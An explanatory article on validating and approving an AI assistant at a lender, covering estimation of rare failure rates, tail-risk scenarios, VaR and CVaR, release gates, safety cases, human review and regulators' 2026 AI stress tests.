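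Drawing ten thousand samples per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The researchers also reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Drawing 10,000 direct samples is enough to check the higher figure but far too few to confirm the lower one. A validator who tried only the original wording could have badly underestimated the risk.

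The results depend on the automated judge that decided which answers were harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a run of 10,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

### Forecasting from the worst test cases

If responses vary, each application has its own chance of a wrongful refusal, and a few applications may account for most of the risk. Extreme-value forecasting uses the worst cases in a small test to predict the worst cases in a much larger deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) adapted this method to language models.

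Their method works in four steps:

1. Estimate the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries with at least that score.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in production, and convert the score back to a probability.

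The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which shows that the largest values from many distributions follow one of a few patterns. Jones and colleagues assumed one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

Suppose the worst one in 100 of the lender's test applications has at least a 0.01% chance of a wrongful refusal, and the worst one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the line continues, −ln p falls by another quarter with every tenfold increase in n. The worst one in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 0.6%, and the worst application in a year of 200,000 would have a chance of nearly 3%.

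To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of information about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer to any of 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. They tested versions of Anthropic's Claude that are now several generations old.

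| | Gumbel forecast | Simpler forecast using all the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | A factor of about 50 | A factor of about 250 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some of the rest must have been off by much more. For forecasts of the worst of 10,000 requests, increasing the test sample from 100 to 1,000 requests cut the average error from a factor of about 140 to about 20.

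In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked whether they contained a key piece of harmful information. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. These probabilities were likely higher, which leaves less room for large errors, but the setting was also closer to real use.

A factor of ten matters to the lender because it could mean 20 wrongful refusals a year instead of two. The method is therefore better suited to early warning than to proving that the assistant meets its target. If it forecasts too many failures, the lender can fix the assistant before paying for 300,000 tests, but the lender still needs stronger evidence if the forecast is good.

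Extrapolation might not save the lender much work either. Measuring a 0.01% chance of refusal takes tens of thousands of runs on a single application. Jones and colleagues avoided this in most of their tests by reading the probability of a fixed sentence directly from the model. But a supplier may not provide those probabilities, and the assistant can refuse a borrower in many ways. The lender could reduce the number of runs by testing every application a few times and then concentrating on those that look most likely to fail.

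Angell and colleagues combined their estimates with this kind of forecast and found that the combination accurately predicted the worst risk among requests held back from the analysis. But their test was fairly easy. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the other 70%, a set little more than twice as large. They also split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request would usually have appeared in both sets.

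### When the estimate no longer applies

All these methods assume that the test cases resemble the real ones. If the lender's 300,000 tests included no seasonal workers, who make up 1% of applicants, a clean result would provide no evidence about the 2,000 decisions a year that concern them. All 2,000 could be wrongful refusals, which is 1,000 times the limit of two. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when queries change between evaluation and deployment, and noted that hostile users may adapt their requests to the model. The lender could compare its test cases with recent applications on income, language, type of hardship and missing documents, but it could not detect differences in anything it had not recorded.

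Importance sampling can miss failures that nobody thought to look for. If a type of application never appears in the tests, weighting the results can't correct for its absence. The lender should therefore keep part of its testing random, even when it has a good idea of where the assistant fails. It can then report a separate upper limit on failures in ordinary cases, like the 120 a year in the example, instead of applying a precise estimate for one group to all applications.

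Dependent tests can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The lender could run each of its 460 agreed applications 652 times and reach almost 300,000 tests. This would show how consistently the assistant handles those 460. But if 0.5% of all applications contained a detail that always caused a wrongful refusal, there would still be about a 10% chance that none of the 460 contained it. The lender would then see no failures in testing, but the assistant would wrongly refuse 1,000 applications a year. Rewording the same applications would help a little, but testing applications with new facts would help far more.

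Failures can also cluster in production. An average of two failures a year might mean none for nine years and then 20 in a single week after a fault in the records system. A test of separate applications would not reveal this pattern, even if it estimated the average correctly.

Undetected failures weaken the limit too. If a grading model catches only half of the assistant's wrongful refusals, 300,000 tests with no detected failures support a limit of four wrongful refusals a year, and the lender would need 600,000 such tests to support a limit of two.

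Finally, the lender may change the assistant after testing it. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the fix could make the software. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the software for a long time without failure. If the lender finds a wrongful refusal on test 250,000 and changes the assistant's instructions, it cannot add 50,000 clean tests and claim 300,000. It has to start again or justify carrying over the earlier evidence.

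Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. An assistant whose failure rate is exactly the tolerated rate has a 5% chance of passing a test of 300,000 cases. If the lender made ten changes that had no effect on that rate and ran a fresh test after each, the chance of at least one pass would be 40%. The risk committee should therefore see the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

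Once the lender has 300,000 cases with known answers, it can rerun them with little extra work whenever the supplier updates the model. But if developers see the cases and adjust the assistant until it passes, the cases will no longer be a fair sample of the applications the assistant will face. Validators can keep most of the cases secret and replace some with recent applications before each run.

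## How tail-risk scenarios are built and used

Suppose the supplier updates the lender's rented model overnight without notice, so the lender does not rerun its tests. The new version treats old payslips as proof of current income, so it refuses many people who have just lost their jobs. The first complaints arrive a week later, and staff treat each one as an isolated mistake. On the tenth day, a team leader notices the pattern and switches the assistant off.

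A tail-risk scenario is a severe but plausible chain of events, like this one, with an estimated frequency and loss. It includes the people, controls and delays that a test of the assistant leaves out. The lender receives about 548 applications a day. If the new version wrongly refuses 30% of them, ten days produce about 1,640 wrongful refusals and $8.2 million in redress. If someone had stopped the assistant after one day, the cost would have been about $820,000. The software fault is the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes from how the lender handles complaints.

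### From a harm to its causes

The team building a scenario first chooses a harm, such as more than 1,000 wrongful refusals in a month, and then traces its possible causes using any of several engineering methods.

A fault tree starts with the harm and works down through its possible causes. At each branch, the team records whether any one cause is enough or whether several must occur together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) on a workshop with 22 experts, traces the large-scale use of this method to a 1975 US study of nuclear reactor safety. That study split a reactor accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. At the lender, mass refusals could result from a bad model update, an error in the relief policy file or a fault in the records system. The bad update leads to mass refusals only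 if the supplier changes the model, the supplier gives no notice, and the change damages hardship decisions.

An event tree works in the opposite direction, starting with the update and splitting at each control depending on whether the control works. One path might end after a day because a check catches the change, while another lasts a month because nobody reads the complaints.

In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts examine each component in turn to work out how it could fail and what would follow. The method is good at finding single faults, such as a document reader that returns blank pages. It is weaker at finding system failures that occur even when every component works as intended.

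That is the strength of STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. For each action, they ask whether harm would follow if someone failed to take it, took it when they shouldn't, took it at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late. For the decision to pause the assistant, they would ask who can pause it on a Sunday and whether the complaints staff know whom to call. In the lender's scenario, each complaints clerk works correctly, but nobody has the job of reading the complaints together.

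Jackson and colleagues warn that the classical methods assume people can list the ways a system might fail, an assumption that fits language models poorly. Questions about control partly avoid this problem. The lender can ask how soon anyone would notice if an update made the assistant refuse people, even without knowing why an update might do that.

### What each control would do

The next step is to write down what each control would do in this scenario and what evidence supports that. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for connecting test evidence to release decisions. Under this method, a control must sit outside the model's own judgement. It can limit what the AI may do, let a person intervene, cap how far a failure spreads, or detect harm. Srivastava gives credit for a safeguard only once someone has shown that it works under realistic failure.

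A reviewer's record on ordinary days may not meet that standard. If the assistant normally refuses half of applicants, the bad update would raise refusals from about 274 to 438 a day. A reviewer who usually catches 90% of wrongful refusals might catch far fewer with 60% more refusals to read. The lender could test this by planting wrongful refusals in the queue on a busy day.

Automated checks need the same treatment. Suppose the lender reruns 20 past applications every morning and compares the decisions with the previous day's. If the update affects 30% of applications at random, the chance that none of the 20 changes is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. The check would almost certainly detect the update, but stopping it requires someone to read the result and have the authority to act on it, including at weekends. Until the lender has run a drill, it might assume that the check stops nine bad updates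 in ten within a day.

### Estimating frequency and loss

Nobody at the lender has seen an update like this, so asking staff how often one would happen invites a guess. Splitting the question helps. If the supplier updates the model four times a year, gives no notice for one update in ten, and one unannounced update in 20 seriously damages hardship decisions, the yearly frequency is

4 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.02, or once in 50 years

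The lender can look for evidence on each number separately, for example by comparing the supplier's notices with the dates when test decisions changed.

The last number has to describe unannounced updates specifically. These may be safer than average if the supplier skips the notice for trivial changes, or more dangerous if it skips the notice when rushing out an emergency fix. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five such numbers has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45, yet most current AI risk models assume independence. A Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which, can represent these links, but it needs many estimates. A yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no influences requires 1,024 separate probabilities.

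Banks have built scenarios for rare operational losses, such as fraud and system failures, for decades. In *Industrialising the challenge process*, Patrick Naim, head of the modelling firm Elseware, and Nedim Baruh, head of operational risk measurement at JPMorganChase, describe how the practice has changed. Under earlier capital rules, scenarios mainly added invented data points to a bank's loss history, and experts estimated how large a loss could be. Validation teams then began to ask what would cause a billion-dollar loss, which experts' opinions alone could not answer.

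Naim's approach splits a scenario into exposure (what an event could affect), occurrence (how likely the event is) and impact (how large the loss would be). Each exposure has to be a unit that an event can hit independently of the others. For a bad update, the lender's exposures are therefore its four updates a year, not its 200,000 applications, because one update affects all the applications. A lender that counted applications would conclude that losses average out over the year, when in this scenario they occur together.

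The interview is sponsored content and Naim has a product to promote, but both men acknowledge the weaknesses. Baruh says it is hard to show that judgements about extreme losses are robust, because such losses rarely happen. Naim warns against false precision and recommends aiming for reasonable orders of magnitude.

Outsiders should then challenge the numbers. At most banks this falls to model validators, who tend to focus on technical matters such as whether the data are complete. Naim has seen a few banks use panels of experts who had no part in designing the scenario. His firm is also experimenting with AI that searches for evidence against a human estimate, such as a 5% chance of an attack that disrupts services for more than four hours. Relevant evidence is difficult to find. For example, a report of hundreds of attacks is of little use if most ended within minutes. The lender's best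 challenger might be an experienced complaints handler. If that person says a pattern usually takes three weeks to emerge, the estimated loss more than doubles, to $17 million.

### Working back from ruin

When people build a scenario forward from a cause, they can use only causes they have thought of. In a reverse stress test, the firm starts with an outcome that would ruin it and works backward to what could produce that outcome. If the lender could absorb $20 million in losses, it would take 4,000 wrongful refusals at $5,000 each to ruin it.

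| Share of applications wrongly refused | Wrongful refusals a day | Days until 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 164 | 24 |
| 5% | 27 | 146 |
| 1% | 5 or 6 | 730 |

The first row is the supplier update again, left running for more than three weeks. In the last row, a scenario the lender had not considered, five or six extra refusals a day go unnoticed among the usual 274 for two years. The morning check would probably miss this fault, because a fault affecting 1% of applications has an 82% chance of touching none of the 20 test cases. Having staff reassess a random sample of refusals would work better.

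The European Central Bank (ECB) used reverse stress testing in 2026 to examine geopolitical risk. It published results for 110 euro-area banks at the end of July, according to Banca d'Italia's *La BCE pubblica i risultati della prova di stress inversa* (2026). Karaca (2026) reports in *ECB'den Avrupa bankalarına kritik uyarı* that banks managed to build scenarios involving war, cyberattacks and broken supply chains, but had important gaps in risk management and crisis planning.

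Scenario designers who start from ruin can still overlook likely causes. The banks designed their own scenarios, and *Crisis?* (Pielichata, 2026) reports that some focused mainly on tariffs, which had shaken markets the year before. The 2026 shock came instead from a conflict in the Middle East that disrupted energy supplies. The lender could guard against this by requiring several scenarios that end in ruin for different reasons, including at least one in which the supplier does nothing wrong.

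### The average, VaR and CVaR

To see how much the scenario matters, the lender can combine it with the assistant's ordinary errors. At the tolerated rate of two wrongful refusals a year, these cost $10,000 in an average year. One year in 50, the supplier update adds $8.2 million. The overall average is therefore

$10,000 + 0.02 × $8.2 million ≈ $174,000 a year

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a firm will not exceed with a stated probability α:

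VaR_α(L) = the smallest ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α

Here L is the year's loss. If ordinary errors occur independently, a year without the bad update has a 94.7% chance of four or fewer wrongful refusals and a 98.3% chance of five or fewer. Such years make up 98% of the total, so the overall chances are 92.8% and 96.4%. The overall chance first exceeds 95% at five refusals, so the 95% VaR is $25,000.

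Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases:

CVaR_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with u running from α to 1

The worst 5% of years consist of the 2% with the bad update, which cost about $8.2 million each, and another 3% with unusually many ordinary errors, which cost about $29,000 each. The 95% CVaR is

(0.02 × $8.2 million + 0.03 × $29,000) / 0.05 ≈ $3.3 million

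The next table repeats the calculation under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Average year | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bad update never happens | $10,000 | $25,000 | $27,000 |
| Once in 50 years | $174,000 | $25,000 | $3.3 million |
| Once in 50 years, with the morning check | $41,000 | $25,000 | $650,000 |
| Once in 10 years | $830,000 | $8.2 million | $8.2 million |

The VaR is the same in the first three rows, so an approver who saw only that figure would conclude that the supplier update doesn't matter and that the morning check is worthless. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, notes the common criticism that VaR ignores the shape of losses beyond its threshold. The choice of threshold can therefore hide a disastrous loss. The lender's VaR is $30,000 at 97% but $8.2 million at 99%.

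The average is the right figure for weighing costs and benefits. The morning check saves about $133,000 a year on average, so it is worth having if it costs less than that. But hardly any year would cost close to the $174,000 average. Most would cost around $10,000, and a lender that budgeted for the average would be unprepared for the rare year that costs far more.

CVaR comes closest to showing whether the lender could survive a bad year, but it is still an average. A CVaR of $3.3 million might reassure a lender with $5 million to spare, even though the scenario's $8.2 million loss would bankrupt it. The approver should see that loss as well as the three summary figures.

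### Borrowed data and weighted consequences

Perrier proposes a way around the shortage of data on AI failures, which is to borrow a distribution of losses or delays from a comparable process. One version starts with the record of an older system, such as warehouse robots that don't use AI, and adds a small chance of something much worse:

F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F_old(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

F(t) is the chance that the outcome is t or less, and ε is the small probability of an extreme failure. A second version starts by assuming the AI behaves exactly like the process it replaces, then adjusts the distribution as real results come in. If the distribution's shape no longer fits the new data, analysts choose a different one.

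The lender might estimate the rate from other software it rents. If three of the last 600 updates caused widespread errors before anyone noticed, the rate is 0.5% per update. With four model updates a year, this again comes to once in 50 years. Because the estimate rests on only three events, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about once in 17 years to once in 240. The true uncertainty is larger, because a language model may fail more or less often than ordinary software.

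The extreme part of the distribution is even harder to estimate. Perrier suggests modelling it with a generalised Pareto distribution and letting experts choose the shape parameter, which sets how quickly very large losses become rare. Few experts could tell from experience whether 0.5 or 0.9 is right, yet the average extreme loss is five times larger at 0.9. At 1 or above, the average is infinite.

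Perrier also points out that AI may make small failures less common while making it more likely that a process goes straight from normal operation to a major breakdown. If the assistant makes fewer everyday mistakes than staff did, its average performance will look better even as the worst case grows, because it could start misreading every payslip at once, which a human team rarely does.

Srivastava's R-BED addresses a different weakness, that most evaluations count failures without weighing their consequences. For a given kind of failure, it calculates

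expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

Ordinary errors at the lender have a probability of one in 100,000, always cause harm because nobody reviews the decisions, and cost $5,000 each, which comes to five cents per application. The supplier update adds 82 cents per application when averaged over all years, about 16 times as much. An evaluation that measured only ordinary accuracy would therefore cover only the smaller part of the risk. Human review lowers the second factor in the formula, the probability that an error causes harm, but not the first, the probability that the error occurs.

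Srivastava lists harms without a natural price in a separate register instead of including them in this sum, so the approver would see a borrower's lost home on its own line. The method also covers harm that occurs without a technical failure, such as when the assistant correctly applies a cruel policy. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions. An expected loss is an average, so it cannot replace a separate analysis of tail risks.

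### When many firms share a supplier

Suppose 20 similar lenders rent the same model, and each faces the same once-in-50-years update. Their combined average loss from it is $3.3 million a year, whether or not the failures are related. If they were unrelated, the chance of failures at ten or more lenders in the same year would be well under one in a billion. If one update affects every lender, the chance of failures at all 20 together is one in 50 each year, with about 33,000 wrongful refusals and a combined loss of $164 million.

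The lenders would also compete for the same help. Each lender's scenario might assume that the supplier will help quickly and that temporary staff are available, but 20 lenders would be asking at once, so a ten-day failure could easily last longer.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a similar risk in trading. A supplier's upgrade can change a fund's results without setting off any alert, because no single component is broken. If other funds use similar models, they may all make the same mistake. In August 2007, forced selling by one or more large funds spread losses to many others with similar holdings but no formal connection. Aldridge and Krawciw simulated this kind of crowding with two trading agents and found that the risk of a joint drawdown, in which both suffer large losses, rose from 39.2% to 79.3%. The data were synthetic,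 so the result illustrates the mechanism but does not measure the risk in real markets.

In its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England set out three scenarios for AI-enabled cyberattacks. In the best, defenders stay ahead of attackers but must patch constantly. In the middle one, large firms defend themselves well, but an attack or emergency shutdown at a common supplier hits several of them at once. In the worst, attackers gain powerful AI quickly, and known but unfixed weaknesses pile up across the system. The Bank gave no probabilities, but warned that AI may change what counts as "severe but plausible" because faster and more widespread disruption has become more credible. Firms that wrote their scenarios a few years ago may therefore need harsher ones.

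### What financial authorities did in 2026

British authorities did the most visible work on AI stress scenarios. In January a parliamentary committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests (Reuters, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, 2026). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. She agreed in the *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) that such tests were valuable, and listed work on AI scenarios for the economy, cyber and operational testing, and markets in which AI agents make similar trades. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had already published two scenarios in which attackers use AI.

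*Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the Bank of England's main tool for tail-risk scenarios, a voluntary test in which firms work out how they would cope with a hypothetical disruption. The 2026 test, which began in April, concerns the failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers, and the Bank will publish its findings in summer 2027. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 test will include a scenario about the most advanced AI. The Bank also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 to practise how authorities would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once.

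The Bank of England is also considering AI turmoil as one option for its next system-wide exercise, which examines how firms' reactions affect one another. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that it has not decided. The current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies. The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements to build a simulated market for studying how language models behave as portfolio managers.

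The concern had grown by November, when the Bank warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI was linking firms more closely through shared technologies and providers.

These exercises mostly concern attacks, outages and market crashes. In the lender's scenario, the assistant keeps running and sends out letters that look normal, so the error can continue for days, whereas firms notice an outage within minutes. The closest match is probably the Bank's 2022 test, in which a disruption corrupted the data in a retail payments system. A similar exercise for AI would test how firms would discover that a working tool had started making bad decisions.

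### How far anyone can check the estimates

The main objection to all these figures is that nobody can compare them with past losses. If the bad update happens once in 50 years on average, the lender has an 82% chance of seeing none in the next ten. If it happens once in ten years, the chance is still 35%. Ten years without a bad update would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower frequency, and the lender will probably have replaced the assistant long before then.

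Incident records from other firms are less useful than they should be. Jackson and colleagues' workshop focused on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but many of the problems it identified also apply to ordinary business tools. Firms report incidents selectively, records often omit which AI capability was involved, and estimates of the damage vary widely between sources. As AI use spreads, it also gets harder to know what losses would have been without it.

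The workshop report offers partial remedies. Analysts can combine test results, incident records and expert judgement, although nobody has settled how to weigh them. They can design tests around a specific scenario, since general benchmarks mainly show that a capability exists, and they can revise a model as evidence arrives. For the lender, the most practical remedy is to check the parts of the estimate instead of the total. After three years it will have seen about 12 updates and will know roughly how many came without notice, even if none caused harm.

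Some numbers will still come from experts. Jackson and colleagues caution that expert judgement is slow and costly to collect, prone to bias, and best gathered in structured sessions with an experienced facilitator. Experts also struggle when they have no earlier data to calibrate on, so their estimates are probably weakest where the lender needs them most. They may also be overconfident. In a KPMG (2026) survey, more than nine in ten banking executives said their bank could withstand a large AI disruption, but around half had run only one scenario test for it and more than a quarter had run none. KPMG sells advice on such matters, and the executives could be right, but many have little evidence either way.

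The lender can test its experts before relying on them. It could ask each one for 90% ranges on 20 quantities that it can look up, such as the number of complaints it received last March. If only 12 of the 20 true values fall inside an expert's ranges, that expert's ranges for the scenario are probably also too narrow.

The combined estimate also depends on how the lender averages the experts' answers. If three experts say once in 10, 50 and 500 years, averaging their yearly probabilities gives about once in 25 years. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest probability, gives about once in 63 years. Neither method is clearly correct, so the approver should see the three original answers.

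Rough estimates can be good enough for a decision. If the morning check costs $20,000 a year, it pays for itself as long as the bad update happens more often than about once in 330 years. Estimates based on the lender's other software range from once in 17 to once in 240 years, so the check would pay for itself even at the lowest rate.

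## How findings become a release decision

The lender's risk committee has two main figures for the hardship assistant. Suppose validators ran 30,000 tests and found no wrongful refusals, which supports an upper limit of 20 wrongful refusals a year at full volume. The supplier-update scenario would cost $8.2 million. To decide whether to release the assistant, the committee has to know how many wrongful refusals and how large a loss it is willing to accept.

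### Criteria, findings and approvers

A release gate is a point that a tool cannot pass until someone with authority permits it. The approver should set the criteria before testing starts. The lender's committee might require:

- no more than two wrongful refusals a year, and no more than one in 100,000 decisions
- a loss of at most $1 million from a bad supplier update, if the controls work
- no unresolved critical findings

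If the committee waited for the results before setting the threshold, the hardship department could argue that 20 wrongful refusals would cost only $100,000, less than the assistant saves in staff time. That might be a good argument, but it is easier to trust when the person making it doesn't yet know which threshold the assistant can meet. If the committee later finds that it chose a bad criterion, it can record why it is changing the criterion and judge the assistant on new tests.

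Validators also find problems that no criterion anticipated, and they grade these findings by severity. At the lender, a finding is critical if the problem could seriously harm borrowers or breach the tolerance, such as an assistant wrongly refusing half of seasonal workers. The tool can't be released to anyone the problem could affect. A major finding, such as a fault that delays letters by a week, needs a fix by an agreed date. A minor finding, such as clumsy wording in a letter, goes on the developers' list. The lender shouldn't combine the grades into one score, because good results elsewhere don't reduce the harm to seasonal workers.

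A useful test of severity is whether the harm can be undone. Syed and colleagues sort uses of AI agents into four tiers and reserve the top one for irreversible harm. A lender can correct a wrongful refusal within a week, but it may not be able to return a borrower's lost home. Syed and colleagues also propose a gate at each of six phases, from specification to monitoring. An early gate could stop a bad idea before anyone pays to build it. Nobody has yet tested their framework in practice.

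The Federal Reserve notes that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation. Whoever approves a tool accepts that risk for the firm, so the approver's rank should rise with the tier. The head of the hardship department has no authority to risk $8.2 million of the lender's money. But senior committees can't make every approval decision. *Model risk*, which presents Risk.net's 2026 survey of 44 banks, reports that one large US bank has between 2,500 and 4,999 models. Many banks are automating their tests of generative AI by having one language model grade another, but few use this to approve tools without a person's decision.

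The gate has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | When it fits | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence meets every criterion for the full use | 300,000 clean tests, and staff stop a simulated bad update within a day |
| Approve with limits | The evidence meets the criteria for a smaller or more closely supervised use | 30,000 clean tests, fewer applications, and a person who reviews refusals |
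| Return | Specific work could bring the tool up to the criteria | The assistant's instructions leave out parental leave |
| Reject | No affordable fix or limit would make the use acceptable | The necessary human review would cost more than the assistant saves |

Approval with limits is defensible only if the criteria stay the same and the use is narrowed until the evidence supports it. It is a tempting compromise because it lets reviewers avoid rejecting a tool. Limits work better when software enforces them. For example, an intake system that sends the assistant no more than 55 applications a day is more reliable than a memo that relies on staff to observe the same limit.

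### Organising the file as a safety case

A committee can have many test reports and still be unsure whether they support release. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. It divides a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on something people can check.

The lender's main claim might be that the assistant can safely decide 55 applications a day if a person reviews every refusal. Three smaller claims support it:

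- The assistant rarely refuses anyone wrongly. The evidence is 30,000 clean tests, and the assumption is that the test applications resemble real ones.
- Reviewers catch most of the wrongful refusals that remain. The evidence is a trial with planted errors, and the assumption is that reviewers are as alert to real ones.
- A bad update would cost less than $1 million. The evidence is the cap in the intake system, and the assumption is that someone notices within ten days.

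Laying out the argument this way lets a validator challenge one step at a time and lets the committee see how doubts add up. If the main claim needs all three smaller claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 86%.

Britain made safety cases a legal requirement for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on one of them, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988. Safety cases can fail badly when people write them to justify a conclusion they already hold. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the crash, partly because those involved assumed an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. The lender could guard against this by asking one validator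 to write the strongest case against release, for the committee to read alongside the case in favour.

### Limits while evidence grows

The lender can gather more evidence in live conditions without exposing all its borrowers to the assistant's mistakes.

| Limit | What it reduces | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running, in which staff make the decisions that count | All direct harm | How borrowers respond to the assistant's questions and letters |
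| Small pilot | The number of people affected | Problems in small groups or under heavy load |
| Cap on volume | The total loss | Each borrower's chance of a wrongful refusal |
| Cap on value | The cost of undeserved relief | Wrongful refusals |
| Human review | Errors that reach borrowers | Errors that reviewers overlook |

In a month of parallel running, the assistant would process about 16,700 applications. If staff investigated every refusal and found none wrong, that result alone would support a limit of 36 wrongful refusals a year at full volume. Comparing the assistant's decisions with staff decisions would take less work but would miss any borrower whom both wrongly refused.

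Suppose the lender then pilots the assistant on 10% of applications, about 55 a day. At the upper limit from the 30,000 tests, the assistant would wrongly refuse two people a year, which is within the lender's tolerance. The supplier-update scenario would cost about $820,000 instead of $8.2 million. But each applicant in the pilot could still face a one in 10,000 chance of a wrongful refusal, ten times what the committee accepts. The pilot therefore needs another control, such as human review.

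The lender should choose the pilot's applications at random. If staff picked simple ones, the results would look better than those at full volume. Even a random pilot would include only about 33 seasonal workers in 60 days, so it couldn't replace tests aimed at that group.

### Does human review catch errors?

Syed and colleagues list two weaknesses of human review. One is approval fatigue, in which people who approve many requests stop reading them closely. The other is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much.

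Even experts can show strong automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. The figures could be quite different for hardship applications, but a reviewer who performs well when the tool is right may still miss most of its mistakes.

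WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*, which reports on the Risk.net survey, finds that only one in five banks use tools to monitor whether human review of generative AI works. These include four of the six largest international banks that answered and two newer competitors. They track measures such as escalations and the number of errors reviewers detect, while others rely on judgement. If those six banks make up the full fifth, only about 30 banks answered the question, so the exact share is uncertain. In ProSight's separate survey, 71% of institutions had a person review AI outputs, which suggests that many depend on a control they have never measured.

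The number of corrections doesn't show how many wrongful refusals reviewers miss. If the lender's reviewers overturn 2% of refusals, perhaps only 2% were wrong and they caught them all, or perhaps 10% were wrong and they missed most of them. The lender can test this by planting known wrongful refusals in the queue. If reviewers catch 29 out of 29, it can conclude with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of such cases. If it decides beforehand to allow one miss, it needs 46 planted cases for the same conclusion. Reviewers may be more alert during the trial than usual, so the lender should keep planting a few cases afterwards.

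The lender could also have reviewers decide some cases before they see the assistant's answer, so that the answer cannot sway them. This takes longer, and the review workload is already heavy. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 274 refusals on a normal day at full volume would take about 46 hours of staff time.

Some senior officials doubt that human review should carry so much weight. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). For the lender, this means that the head of the hardship department should answer for a wrongful refusal even if a reviewer clicked "approve". Otherwise the department could blame its reviewers for missing errors it never gave them time to find.

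### Using a tool before validation ends

The Federal Reserve lets a bank use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent. The bank should then limit the model's use or monitor it closely, pay more attention to the model's limitations, and tell the relevant people about them.

Granting an exception can be more cautious than waiting. If a flood led thousands of borrowers to apply for hardship relief in one week, waiting a month for validators could harm them more than letting the assistant grant relief in clear cases.

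SR 26-2 neither defines urgency nor sets a time limit, so exceptions can become routine. Suppose the lender launches nine high-tier tools a year but has enough validators for only six. If it grants exceptions for the other three, it will have 12 unvalidated high-tier tools after four years. Each exception may have seemed reasonable, but together they hide a shortage of validators.

The lender can set an expiry date for each exception. On that date, the software turns the tool off unless a more senior approver has renewed the exception. The committee can also cap the number of exceptions in force. Once the lender reaches the cap, it has to hire validators, delay launches or withdraw a tool.

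### What happens when the tool fails

A fallback plan sets out who stops a failing tool, who does its work in the meantime and how the firm repairs the damage. According to *Model risk*, many banks do not document failure plans for Tier 1 models, even though these are the models whose failure would matter most. Validation before deployment is strong, but some banks, including a few large ones, handle later breaches of limits case by case.

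The survey behind American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* does not support the even larger gap that the headline suggests. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, asked 230 US bankers where their bank was least prepared for AI risk. Some 34% chose kill switches and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. A banker could choose kill switches even if the bank had one, or choose another area even if it had none, so the survey cannot show how many banks lack them.

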